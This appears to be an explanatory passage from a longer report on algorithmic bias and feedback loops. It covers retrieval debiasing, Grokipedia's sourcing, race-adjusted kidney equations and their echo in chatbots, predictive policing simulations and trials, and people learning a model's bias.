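Kim and colleagues tried to correct the bias by retraining the embedder, which is far smaller than the language model. They produced 120 versions, half for gender and half for political bias, and found that the bias of the whole system followed a nearly straight line:

system bias = s × embedder bias + language model bias + noise

Here s is the model's sensitivity to the documents. If the language model favours men, a neutral embedder leaves that preference in place, so the embedder has to favour women. For the three Llama models, answers were balanced when the embedder's score was between 0.32 and 0.38, meaning about two-thirds of the top documents were about women. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a model with 405 billion in this way, with almost no loss in search quality.

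The right correction differs between models and topics. For political questions, Mistral needed an embedder score of 0.53 in the conservative direction to offset its liberal answers, while the largest Llama model needed only 0.04. A developer who replaces the language model may therefore have to adjust the embedder again.

Zhao and colleagues instead changed the order of the documents. They estimated how strongly each position in the list affects the answer, then chose the most relevant documents for which the predicted bias stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the results for gender. Relevance is 1 if the system keeps the most relevant of its 20 candidate documents, and 0 if it keeps the least relevant.

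| Model | Documents read | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | −0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 |

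All four models met the target with two documents, but only Qwen did with five, partly because the straight-line prediction became less reliable. For Gemma, the prediction explained only 40 percent of the variation.

In most settings, balancing gender reduced relevance more than balancing political views did, because the candidates included fewer women. Gaps in Wikipedia limit the method, since a reranker can move a woman's biography up the list only if someone has written it.

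A system that is balanced overall can also have opposite biases on different topics. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that favoured women on questions about human rights and men on questions about actors and filmmakers. Across nine topics, the gaps averaged almost exactly zero, but their average size, ignoring direction, was about 1.7 percentage points. Adapting the reranker separately for each topic cut this to 0.8 points without reducing accuracy, and cut it by 40 percent on a second set of questions. A single reranker for all the topics did not help. These gaps are much smaller than those in the biography experiment, perhaps because the models could answer "both".

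Park and colleagues also found that fair search results do not guarantee fair answers. The system retrieved the woman's article more reliably in eight of the nine topics, but its answers still favoured the man in four. Their questions came from a dataset built with facts from Wikidata, so the test could include only people whom Wikidata covers. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (2026) proposes measuring how much retrieval improves the accuracy of answers to questions about each group, which may be better suited to missing information. If a collection has little about rural Africa, retrieval should improve answers about that region less.

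### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had accused of spreading "legacy media propaganda". Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, produces the articles. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 of them, nearly the whole site, within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but did this research independently.

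Much of the text came from Wikipedia. About 56 percent of the articles carried a notice saying so, and their average similarity to the Wikipedia version was 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. The others averaged 0.77, but some also contained text copied exactly. An article about an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error, "Commissioned on 1996", without crediting Wikipedia.

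Copying from Wikipedia reproduces its gaps, and Grokipedia's selection of articles may have widened them. At launch, Grokipedia had about 12 percent as many articles as the English Wikipedia, mostly on popular subjects. Readers in the US, the UK, India, Canada and Australia made 95 percent of the visits to the equivalent Wikipedia pages. People whom few English-speaking readers look up were therefore less likely to have an article, though Triedman and Mantzarlis did not break down the people covered by gender or nationality.

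Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but of lower quality. The table uses Wikipedia editors' ratings of publications they have often debated.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia's ratings of sources naturally favour Wikipedia and leave most sources unrated, but independent ratings of news sites showed a similar difference. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the Wikipedia articles cited neither.

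In 1,050 cases, the citation linked to a conversation with Grok. In the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, the source for a statement about a food contamination scandal is a chat in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A person can prompt a model to produce a claim, and the same model or a related one can later cite it as evidence. In this small feedback loop, the citation makes the claim look better supported than it is.

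Political and controversial articles changed the most. Articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial averaged a similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest. Grokipedia's article on American media bias describes an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major news outlets, while Wikipedia's begins with the history of partisan newspapers. Triedman and Mantzarlis treat such examples as suggestive, because they read only a few and their similarity score can miss a change of one or two loaded words.

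Later research has examined the slant more systematically. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an earlier comparison found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings, but that Grokipedia was modestly and consistently to the right of Wikipedia. This difference is smaller than the most striking examples suggest. The articles may also have changed since then. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, cite a Lawfare article in which DiResta and Robertson reported that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing edits in April without announcing it.

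Triedman and Mantzarlis did not test whether chatbots other than Grok cite Grokipedia, so their study cannot show how far Grokipedia's errors spread. An auditor could test for such citations by asking several chatbots with web search the same questions and recording their sources. Citations could understate Grokipedia's influence, because developers can also include its articles in pretraining data, and a model's answers would not show which claims came from there.

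## Race adjustments in kidney tests, repeated by language models

Experts can also write a bias directly into a system's rules. An early case is an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed it to reduce the work of choosing applicants to interview and to make the choices more consistent. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, he analysed how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

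The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The program added no bias beyond the selectors' own. Many of the staff did not know what was in it, and those who did failed to report it. In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could act against employers and schools. The commission published its report in February 1988, and the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament.

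American medicine had a similar rule for more than 20 years, in a formula that anyone could look up.

### A multiplier for Black patients

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly requires an infusion and timed blood and urine samples, so doctors usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter less.

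The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which laboratories around the world adopted, calculates eGFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. If the patient is Black, it multiplies the result by 1.159. A kidney specialist told HCPLive (2026) that before 2021, American laboratories typically reported two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

For a 59-year-old man with 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the equation gives an eGFR of 18.0 if he is white and 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9 if he is Black. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can usually start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower, so only the white man qualifies, even though their blood tests are identical. A Black patient qualifies once his unadjusted result falls to 20 / 1.159 = 17.3. If it falls by 2 points a year, he starts accumulating waiting time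 about 16 months later than a white patient with the same results.

### Where the multiplier came from

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the adjustment to a 1999 equation that used data from a study of diet and kidney disease, which had measured GFR directly in 1,628 patients. At the same measured GFR, age and sex, the Black patients had more creatinine in their blood on average, so an equation without race would have underestimated their kidney function. A simplified version of the 1999 equation multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21.

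The 2009 equation used ten studies with a total of 8,254 people (*Kidney function estimation equations*). Among people with the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was on average 15.9 percent higher in Black participants, so the equation multiplied their estimates by 1.159. This factor was meant to correct a statistical bias, since estimates for these participants would otherwise have been too low on average.

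The difference was much better supported than the explanation for it. The 1999 paper said that Black people have more muscle on average, but the studies it cited had unrepresentative samples and no validated way to measure muscle. Diet could also have contributed, and none of the equations accounted for muscle mass or diet.

The data on race were poor as well. In the 1999 study, staff assigned each patient a race based on skin colour and counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other patients as white. Many of the Black participants in the 2009 data came from a single study of people with high blood pressure and kidney disease, nearly half of whom had an annual income below $15,000. An average from this group then applied to every Black patient, regardless of build, diet or ancestry.

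The results from other countries are probably the best evidence against a biological explanation. The equation performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the multiplier led to substantial overestimates of kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If the multiplier had captured something Black people share, it should have worked in those places too. Overestimates are a particular concern for Black Americans, who develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans and may be treated later if their kidneys look healthier than they are.

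### The equation of 2021

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deleting the multiplier from the 2009 equation, without changing the rest, would classify about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. Some would have benefited from earlier treatment, but others would have had healthier kidneys than the result suggested and might have received too low a dose of drugs that the kidneys clear from the body.

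Researchers instead developed a new equation without race, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives as

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is the creatinine level, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The 59-year-old man's creatinine is above 0.9, so the "min" term equals 1 and his result is

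142 × (3.5/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^59 ≈ 19.3

If he is Black, his eGFR drops from 20.9 to 19.3, so he now qualifies for the waiting list. If he is white, it rises from 18.0 to 19.3, so his kidneys look slightly healthier.

The new equation's errors still differ by race. It tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes. The 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black. The European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without the separate values for Black patients.

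Some trade-off is unavoidable when GFR is estimated from creatinine alone. If two groups have different average creatinine levels at the same GFR, an equation that ignores the groups cannot be right on average for both. Choosing between the equations therefore means deciding which errors do more harm, and that may differ between a transplant referral and a drug dose.

A second blood test makes the choice easier. It measures cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter and that diet affects less than it affects creatinine. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that race-free equations using both substances are more accurate and leave a smaller difference between Black and non-Black people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis that also covered equations with a race term, found that the two-substance equations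 had an average error of 1.8 points for both groups, although the figure for Black participants was very uncertain.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based eGFR calculations for its purposes in July 2022. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports that hospitals had a year from January 2023 to search their waiting lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race multiplier, and to request credit for the lost time. One patient told Good Morning America that her official start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

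By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years (HealthDay, 2026). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The study behind the credit figures, by Khazanchi and co-workers, also found that Black patients received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings after the policy began than before, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but most of them would have affected both groups.

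The remedy has to use race, since only patients registered as Black are eligible. It also depends on old laboratory results, which a hospital may not find or may not look for. Under stricter rules that took effect in September 2025, hospitals need written procedures for confirming a patient's race and searching the records, according to a policy notice from OPTN (2025).

Outside the transplant system, nobody could order every hospital to change at once. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to the new equation for medication decisions. In October, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) still described adoption as uneven. A growing number of medical specialties have nevertheless dropped race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

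### What chatbots said in 2023

The old equation remains in textbooks, articles and web pages, which language models are also trained on. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) put nine questions to ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Some were about kidney and lung formulas, and others were about false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin. Because the answers vary, the researchers asked each question five times in fresh conversations, which gave 45 responses per model. Two doctors checked each response for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

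All four models produced some race-based medical claims. When asked "How do I calculate eGFR?", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended using race in some of the five runs, though the question did not mention it. Some answers justified this with the claim about muscle mass. For lung capacity, the models mentioned race only if the question did. In one response to such a question, GPT-4 wrote that normal values are 10 to 15 percent lower for Black people. All four models also described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness.

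The models did well on other subjects. None of their answers endorsed the claim that white people have larger brains, and nearly all of their answers about the genetics of race were appropriate. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during post-training may have corrected the models on notorious topics. This would fit the study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which post-training improved what models wrote about African Americans but not how they judged the dialect. Someone rating chatbot answers would recognise a claim about brain size as racist, but could easily miss the race multiplier of 1.159 in a kidney function equation.

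The study was small and was designed to test whether bad answers occur, so it cannot show how often doctors would get one. Timing may explain part of the kidney result. OpenAI said GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, around the time the race-free equation appeared, so the model had little chance to learn it.

### Measuring the multiplier in newer models

Later tests have given mixed results. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. Its answers on lung capacity made no inappropriate claims about race, but the researchers still found some of the behaviour from the 2023 study. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 participants, including doctors, students and engineers, wrote medical prompts meant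 to expose faults of every kind. Reviewers judged 20.4 percent of GPT-4o's responses inappropriate, compared with 16.5 percent for the older GPT-4.

Neither study measured how much race changes a kidney estimate. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, did this by inventing 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or white). They asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR, then fitted an equation of the CKD-EPI form to the answers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions:

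log(eGFR) = terms for creatinine, age and sex + log(ε) × Black

"Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients, and ε is the multiplier that best fits the model's answers. For example, if the natural logarithm of the estimate is 0.142 higher for Black patients, ε is e^0.142 ≈ 1.153. The table shows the effect of each multiplier on a result of 18.

| | Multiplier for Black patients | A result of 18 becomes |
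|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 reproduced the old adjustment almost exactly but was much worse at the rest of the calculation. Its estimates averaged 111.7, compared with 97.4 from the 2009 equation for the same patients. Claude's multiplier was larger than the 2009 equation's and close to the older equation's 1.21. It may have come from that older equation, but Han and colleagues did not test this. The version of Claude they used dates from October 2024, three years after the race-free equation, so an early training cutoff is not a good explanation for its race adjustment.

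The prompts gave only four facts about each patient, including race, which may have encouraged the models to use it. But Gemini received the same information and barely used race, so the prompts alone cannot explain the other two results.

All three models are now old. No one seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still apply the multiplier. If a chatbot does apply it, people have less reason to trust that the chatbot is accurate for everyone. They also have less reason to trust that its faults can be found, because no line of its code contains the number and Han and colleagues needed 20,000 prompts per model to estimate it.

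### Why a withdrawn rule survives

Documents that repeat a guideline remain after it is withdrawn. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in which some wrong answers came from outdated guidelines. GPT-5 was better at choosing the current advice than small models such as Qwen3-4B, but all models were less accurate on more recent guidelines. Training cutoffs did not fully explain this. A likely reason is that older guidelines appear more often in the pretraining text, because people have been citing them for years.

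Tests of medical calculation can reinforce the problem. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, audited MedCalc-Bench Verified, which tests models on 55 medical formulas. They raised concerns about 16, including a kidney equation with a race factor of 1.212. Current guidelines have replaced four of the formulas, but a model still has to reproduce the old versions to score. When a 32-billion-parameter model received the formulas and wrote code to do the arithmetic, its score on those four rose from 36.5 to 90 percent, which means it applied outdated rules more reliably.

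Developers can also use such answers as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would teach a new model the old factor. Even people who work on these systems can easily overlook it. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) prints two programs that calculate eGFR as examples of coding errors. It identifies errors in the adjustment for women but does not comment on the line that sets the race factor to 1.212 for Black patients.

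Giving a model the current guideline only partly prevents outdated advice. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,709 revised recommendations in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8 percent of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5 percent. Even the strongest of the 14 models had a gap of 20.1 percentage points between recognition and full incorporation. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated advice but did not significantly improve full incorporation.

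It is safer to have software run a verified formula than to have a language model do the arithmetic. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested a library of 22 hand-written calculators. Given the correct patient data, it was right in all 440 cases it covered, but it gave no answer in the other 660. They recommend using such a library where one exists and recording the version of each formula. Programmers can then replace a formula when a guideline changes, and doctors can check which version the software used.

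This does not help with models that learn from patient records. Such a model can be biased without using race as an input, like the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing race is not enough, because the effects of past adjustments remain in the data. Records from before 2021 may contain eGFR values that a laboratory multiplied by 1.159, along with the decisions doctors based on them. A developer can recalculate the values if the records include the creatinine results, but cannot recover the referrals doctors would have made with the lower number.

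## Predictive policing: decisions that produce the next training data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Police send officers to the forecast locations, and the officers record the crimes they find there, so the software helps produce the data it later learns from. Recorded crime is a proxy label, like cost in the hospital algorithm, but it also changes in response to the predictions.

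Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B because they used to patrol A more. One patrol goes out each day and records one crime wherever it goes. The table shows the records after 100 days for three ways of choosing the patrol's district.

| How the patrol chooses | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
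| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Always the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| At random, in proportion to the records (average result) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Each district on alternate days | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Only the last rule, which ignores the records, moves A's share towards the true figure of 50 percent. Under the first rule, the patrol never visits B, so nobody finds out that B has as much crime as A. The forecast seems to work, because the patrol finds a crime in A every day. This damages trust that a system treats groups alike, and the fault is hard to find because the new records appear to confirm the old ones.

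### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this on drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of such software. It adapts a model of earthquakes, in which each shock temporarily raises the risk of another nearby. For each small area of a city, the expected rate of crime at time t is

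λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum covers all earlier crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each record initially adds θω to the rate, an amount that fades at a speed set by ω. For example, if θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a new record raises the forecast by 0.03 crimes a day, and the effect halves about every seven days.

The formula does not include race. According to the news organisation The Markup (2021), PredPol argued that this ruled out the civil rights violations seen with other systems. But if police have patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily because of who lives there, the records will reflect that.

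Lum and Isaac estimated how far Oakland's police records differed from actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, yet two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

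Up to this point, the algorithm had only reproduced a skew in the records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between its forecasts for targeted areas and for other areas then widened over the year.

*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from Lum's research group, HRDAG, explains that the comparison with drug use assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. This is more plausible for possession, which made up about 65 percent of the recorded incidents, than for dealing. The feedback result does not depend on that assumption. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that even representative records would become unrepresentative once police found extra crime in the targeted places. The result does depend on the amount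 of extra crime, which the researchers set at 20 percent without measuring it.

Oakland's police had not used these forecasts. The Markup later analysed real PredPol predictions for 38 jurisdictions and found that whiter and wealthier neighbourhoods nearly always received fewer. The analysis cannot show that feedback caused this disparity, because the targeted neighbourhoods may have had more reported crime.

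### Why the records do not correct themselves

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model called a Pólya urn to show why a small error in the records does not disappear as more data arrive. The urn holds one red ball for each crime recorded in district A and one black ball for each in district B. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

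If the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the final share is a random draw from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has an average of 60 percent. About 95 percent of draws fall between 50 and 69 percent. As patrols continue, the police become more certain of the share they have recorded, even though it is probably wrong.

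Unequal crime produces a different result. Suppose that a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. If n is the number of balls for each district, B's expected share of the new balls is

0.11 × n(B) / [0.10 × n(A) + 0.11 × n(B)]

When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, B's share of new balls is 52.4 percent, which is its correct share of crime. But once B's share of the urn reaches 52.4 percent, its share of new balls rises to 54.8 percent, because patrols visit B more often and find more on each visit. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so the only stable outcome is for B's share of the urn to approach 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens with probability 1.

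The proof describes the very long run, which is too far off to matter when the crime rates are this close. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need about 14,000 balls before B's share reached 60 percent, and more than 3 trillion before it reached 90 percent. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol's software does.

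Ensign and colleagues included both in a simulation based on the Oakland data. They compared the two districts with the most records (609 and 379) and gave every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Based on the estimates of drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

Police also learn about crimes from residents who call them, and these reports arrive wherever the patrol happens to be. If reported crimes and those found by patrols count equally, and both reflect the true rates, the urn settles at the value of x that satisfies

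x = a(1 + x) / [a(1 + x) + b(2 − x)]

Here x is the first district's share of patrols, and a and b are the two districts' crime rates. With the Oakland estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, x is about 60 percent, which is above the correct 56.7 percent but far from 100. This loop should therefore distort a forecast built on burglaries, which victims usually report, much less than one built on drug arrests.

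But reports from residents can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-workers that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where fewer victims went to the police got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted, so the likely harm there is too little protection.

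### Reweighting the crimes that patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes found in places that police visit often. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime and a patrol finds one crime a day in either, but it spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The raw counts are 90 and 10. Dividing each count by the probability of a visit gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 and 10 / 0.1 = 100, so the districts look equal. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

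The researchers used a version that filters out records instead of weighting them. It drops 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B, which leaves nine from each. In the urn, this made the shares converge on the true crime rates. It also worked with PredPol's algorithm, which they ran 300 times, each for a simulated year. The forecasts still varied a good deal with the filter, but around the correct ratio, whereas without it they swung widely and did not settle there. Police could apply the filter without access to the software's code, because it changes only the input.

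The correction works only if every district has some chance of a visit. In the first example, the patrol always goes to the district with more records, so B is never visited and has no new records to weight. A department would have to send some patrols at random and explain to residents why it was not sending them all where it expected the most crime. The correction also assumes that officers find crimes at the same rate as they occur. If they stop people more readily in one district, correcting for the number of visits does not remove that bias.

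### Is the software worse than an ordinary crime map?

Police were sending patrols to "hot spots" on crime maps long before they had forecasting software, and the maps use the same records as the software. Semsar and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore, using the city's recorded crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance. The researchers simulated 300 days in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents also reported crimes.

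PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But officers became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol's method, and in six with a map of the previous month's crimes. Replacing the software with a map would therefore not remove the feedback loop, although the software might be worse over a longer period.

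The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol's forecasts shifted towards Black neighbourhoods with records of aggravated assault, but towards white ones in most settings with records of all crimes. Oakland's results may therefore not apply everywhere. However, Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so their simulation left out the skew in the original records that drove the Oakland result.

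### The trial in Los Angeles

In a simulation, researchers set the true amount of crime, so they can show that a feedback loop follows from certain assumptions, but not how officers would behave. The main evidence on officers' behaviour comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the trial's arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018).

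Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and were encouraged to patrol them in their spare time. An algorithm of the PredPol type selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the other days. The officers did not know whether the algorithm or an analyst had selected the boxes. The analysis covered 249 days with the algorithm and 261 with analysts.

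The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Chance alone could easily produce differences as large as those observed. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third.

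This is good evidence that using a computer's map instead of an analyst's does not immediately lead officers to arrest many more Black and Latino people. It does not show that the arrests were fair. Brantingham and colleagues state that both methods could have led to arrests with the same underlying bias, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day, so crimes recorded under either method became part of the records that both used later. Any feedback loop would have affected both groups. A better test would assign each district to one method for several years and compare the districts' crime records with a survey of victims.

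The trial's forecasts also used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which the public usually reports. Under the urn model, these crimes should produce only a weak feedback loop, so the trial is compatible with the Oakland simulation. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the study to PredPol's founders, so it was not independent.

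### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Standalone predictive policing has largely receded in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026). Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes. SoundThinking has since taken over its clients and includes forecasting in a larger set of police products.

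Systems that score individuals can have a similar loop. Chicago's "heat list" used arrest data to estimate who might shoot someone or be shot. An evaluation of the first version found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot but more likely to be arrested. Those arrests could have raised their later scores. The city ended the programme in 2019.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some systems of this second type since February 2025. The ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime when those predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover all crime forecasting, so software that only predicts where burglaries will happen is generally allowed under it. Software that helps a person assess verifiable facts linked to a crime is also exempt, according to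 CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. A feedback loop in place-based forecasts can therefore continue under the ban.

In January 2026 the British government announced plans to spend £115 million on police use of AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* (2026). Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for binding rules on the data that police can use, and for independent tests before and during deployment. In the United States, Border Patrol units analyse financial records and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media that Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarised in September 2026. If the results of those stops guide later searches, the units will learn only about the people police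 chose to stop.

### People who learn a model's bias

A system's output can also influence people's judgements, which then become training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

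The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups. The same network was 96 percent accurate and almost unbiased when trained on correct labels. The amplification came from noise in the human answers, only 63 percent of which were correct. When the researchers used random labels, 53 percent of them "more sad", the network had no useful pattern to learn and gave that answer every time, like the classifier that calls every nurse a woman.

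New participants then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Other participants worked with answers from people who had studied the first group's responses. The researchers also misled some participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI. The table shows how often participants chose "more sad" before they saw the other answer.

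| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | First block of trials | Last block of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | People | No significant change (51.5% on average) | |

Participants had learned the network's bias and applied it to faces before seeing its answers for them. Both the stronger bias in the network's answers and participants' belief that the answers came from an AI contributed to this. Participants changed their minds 33 percent of the time when an AI's answer differed from their own, but only 11 percent of the time when a person's did.

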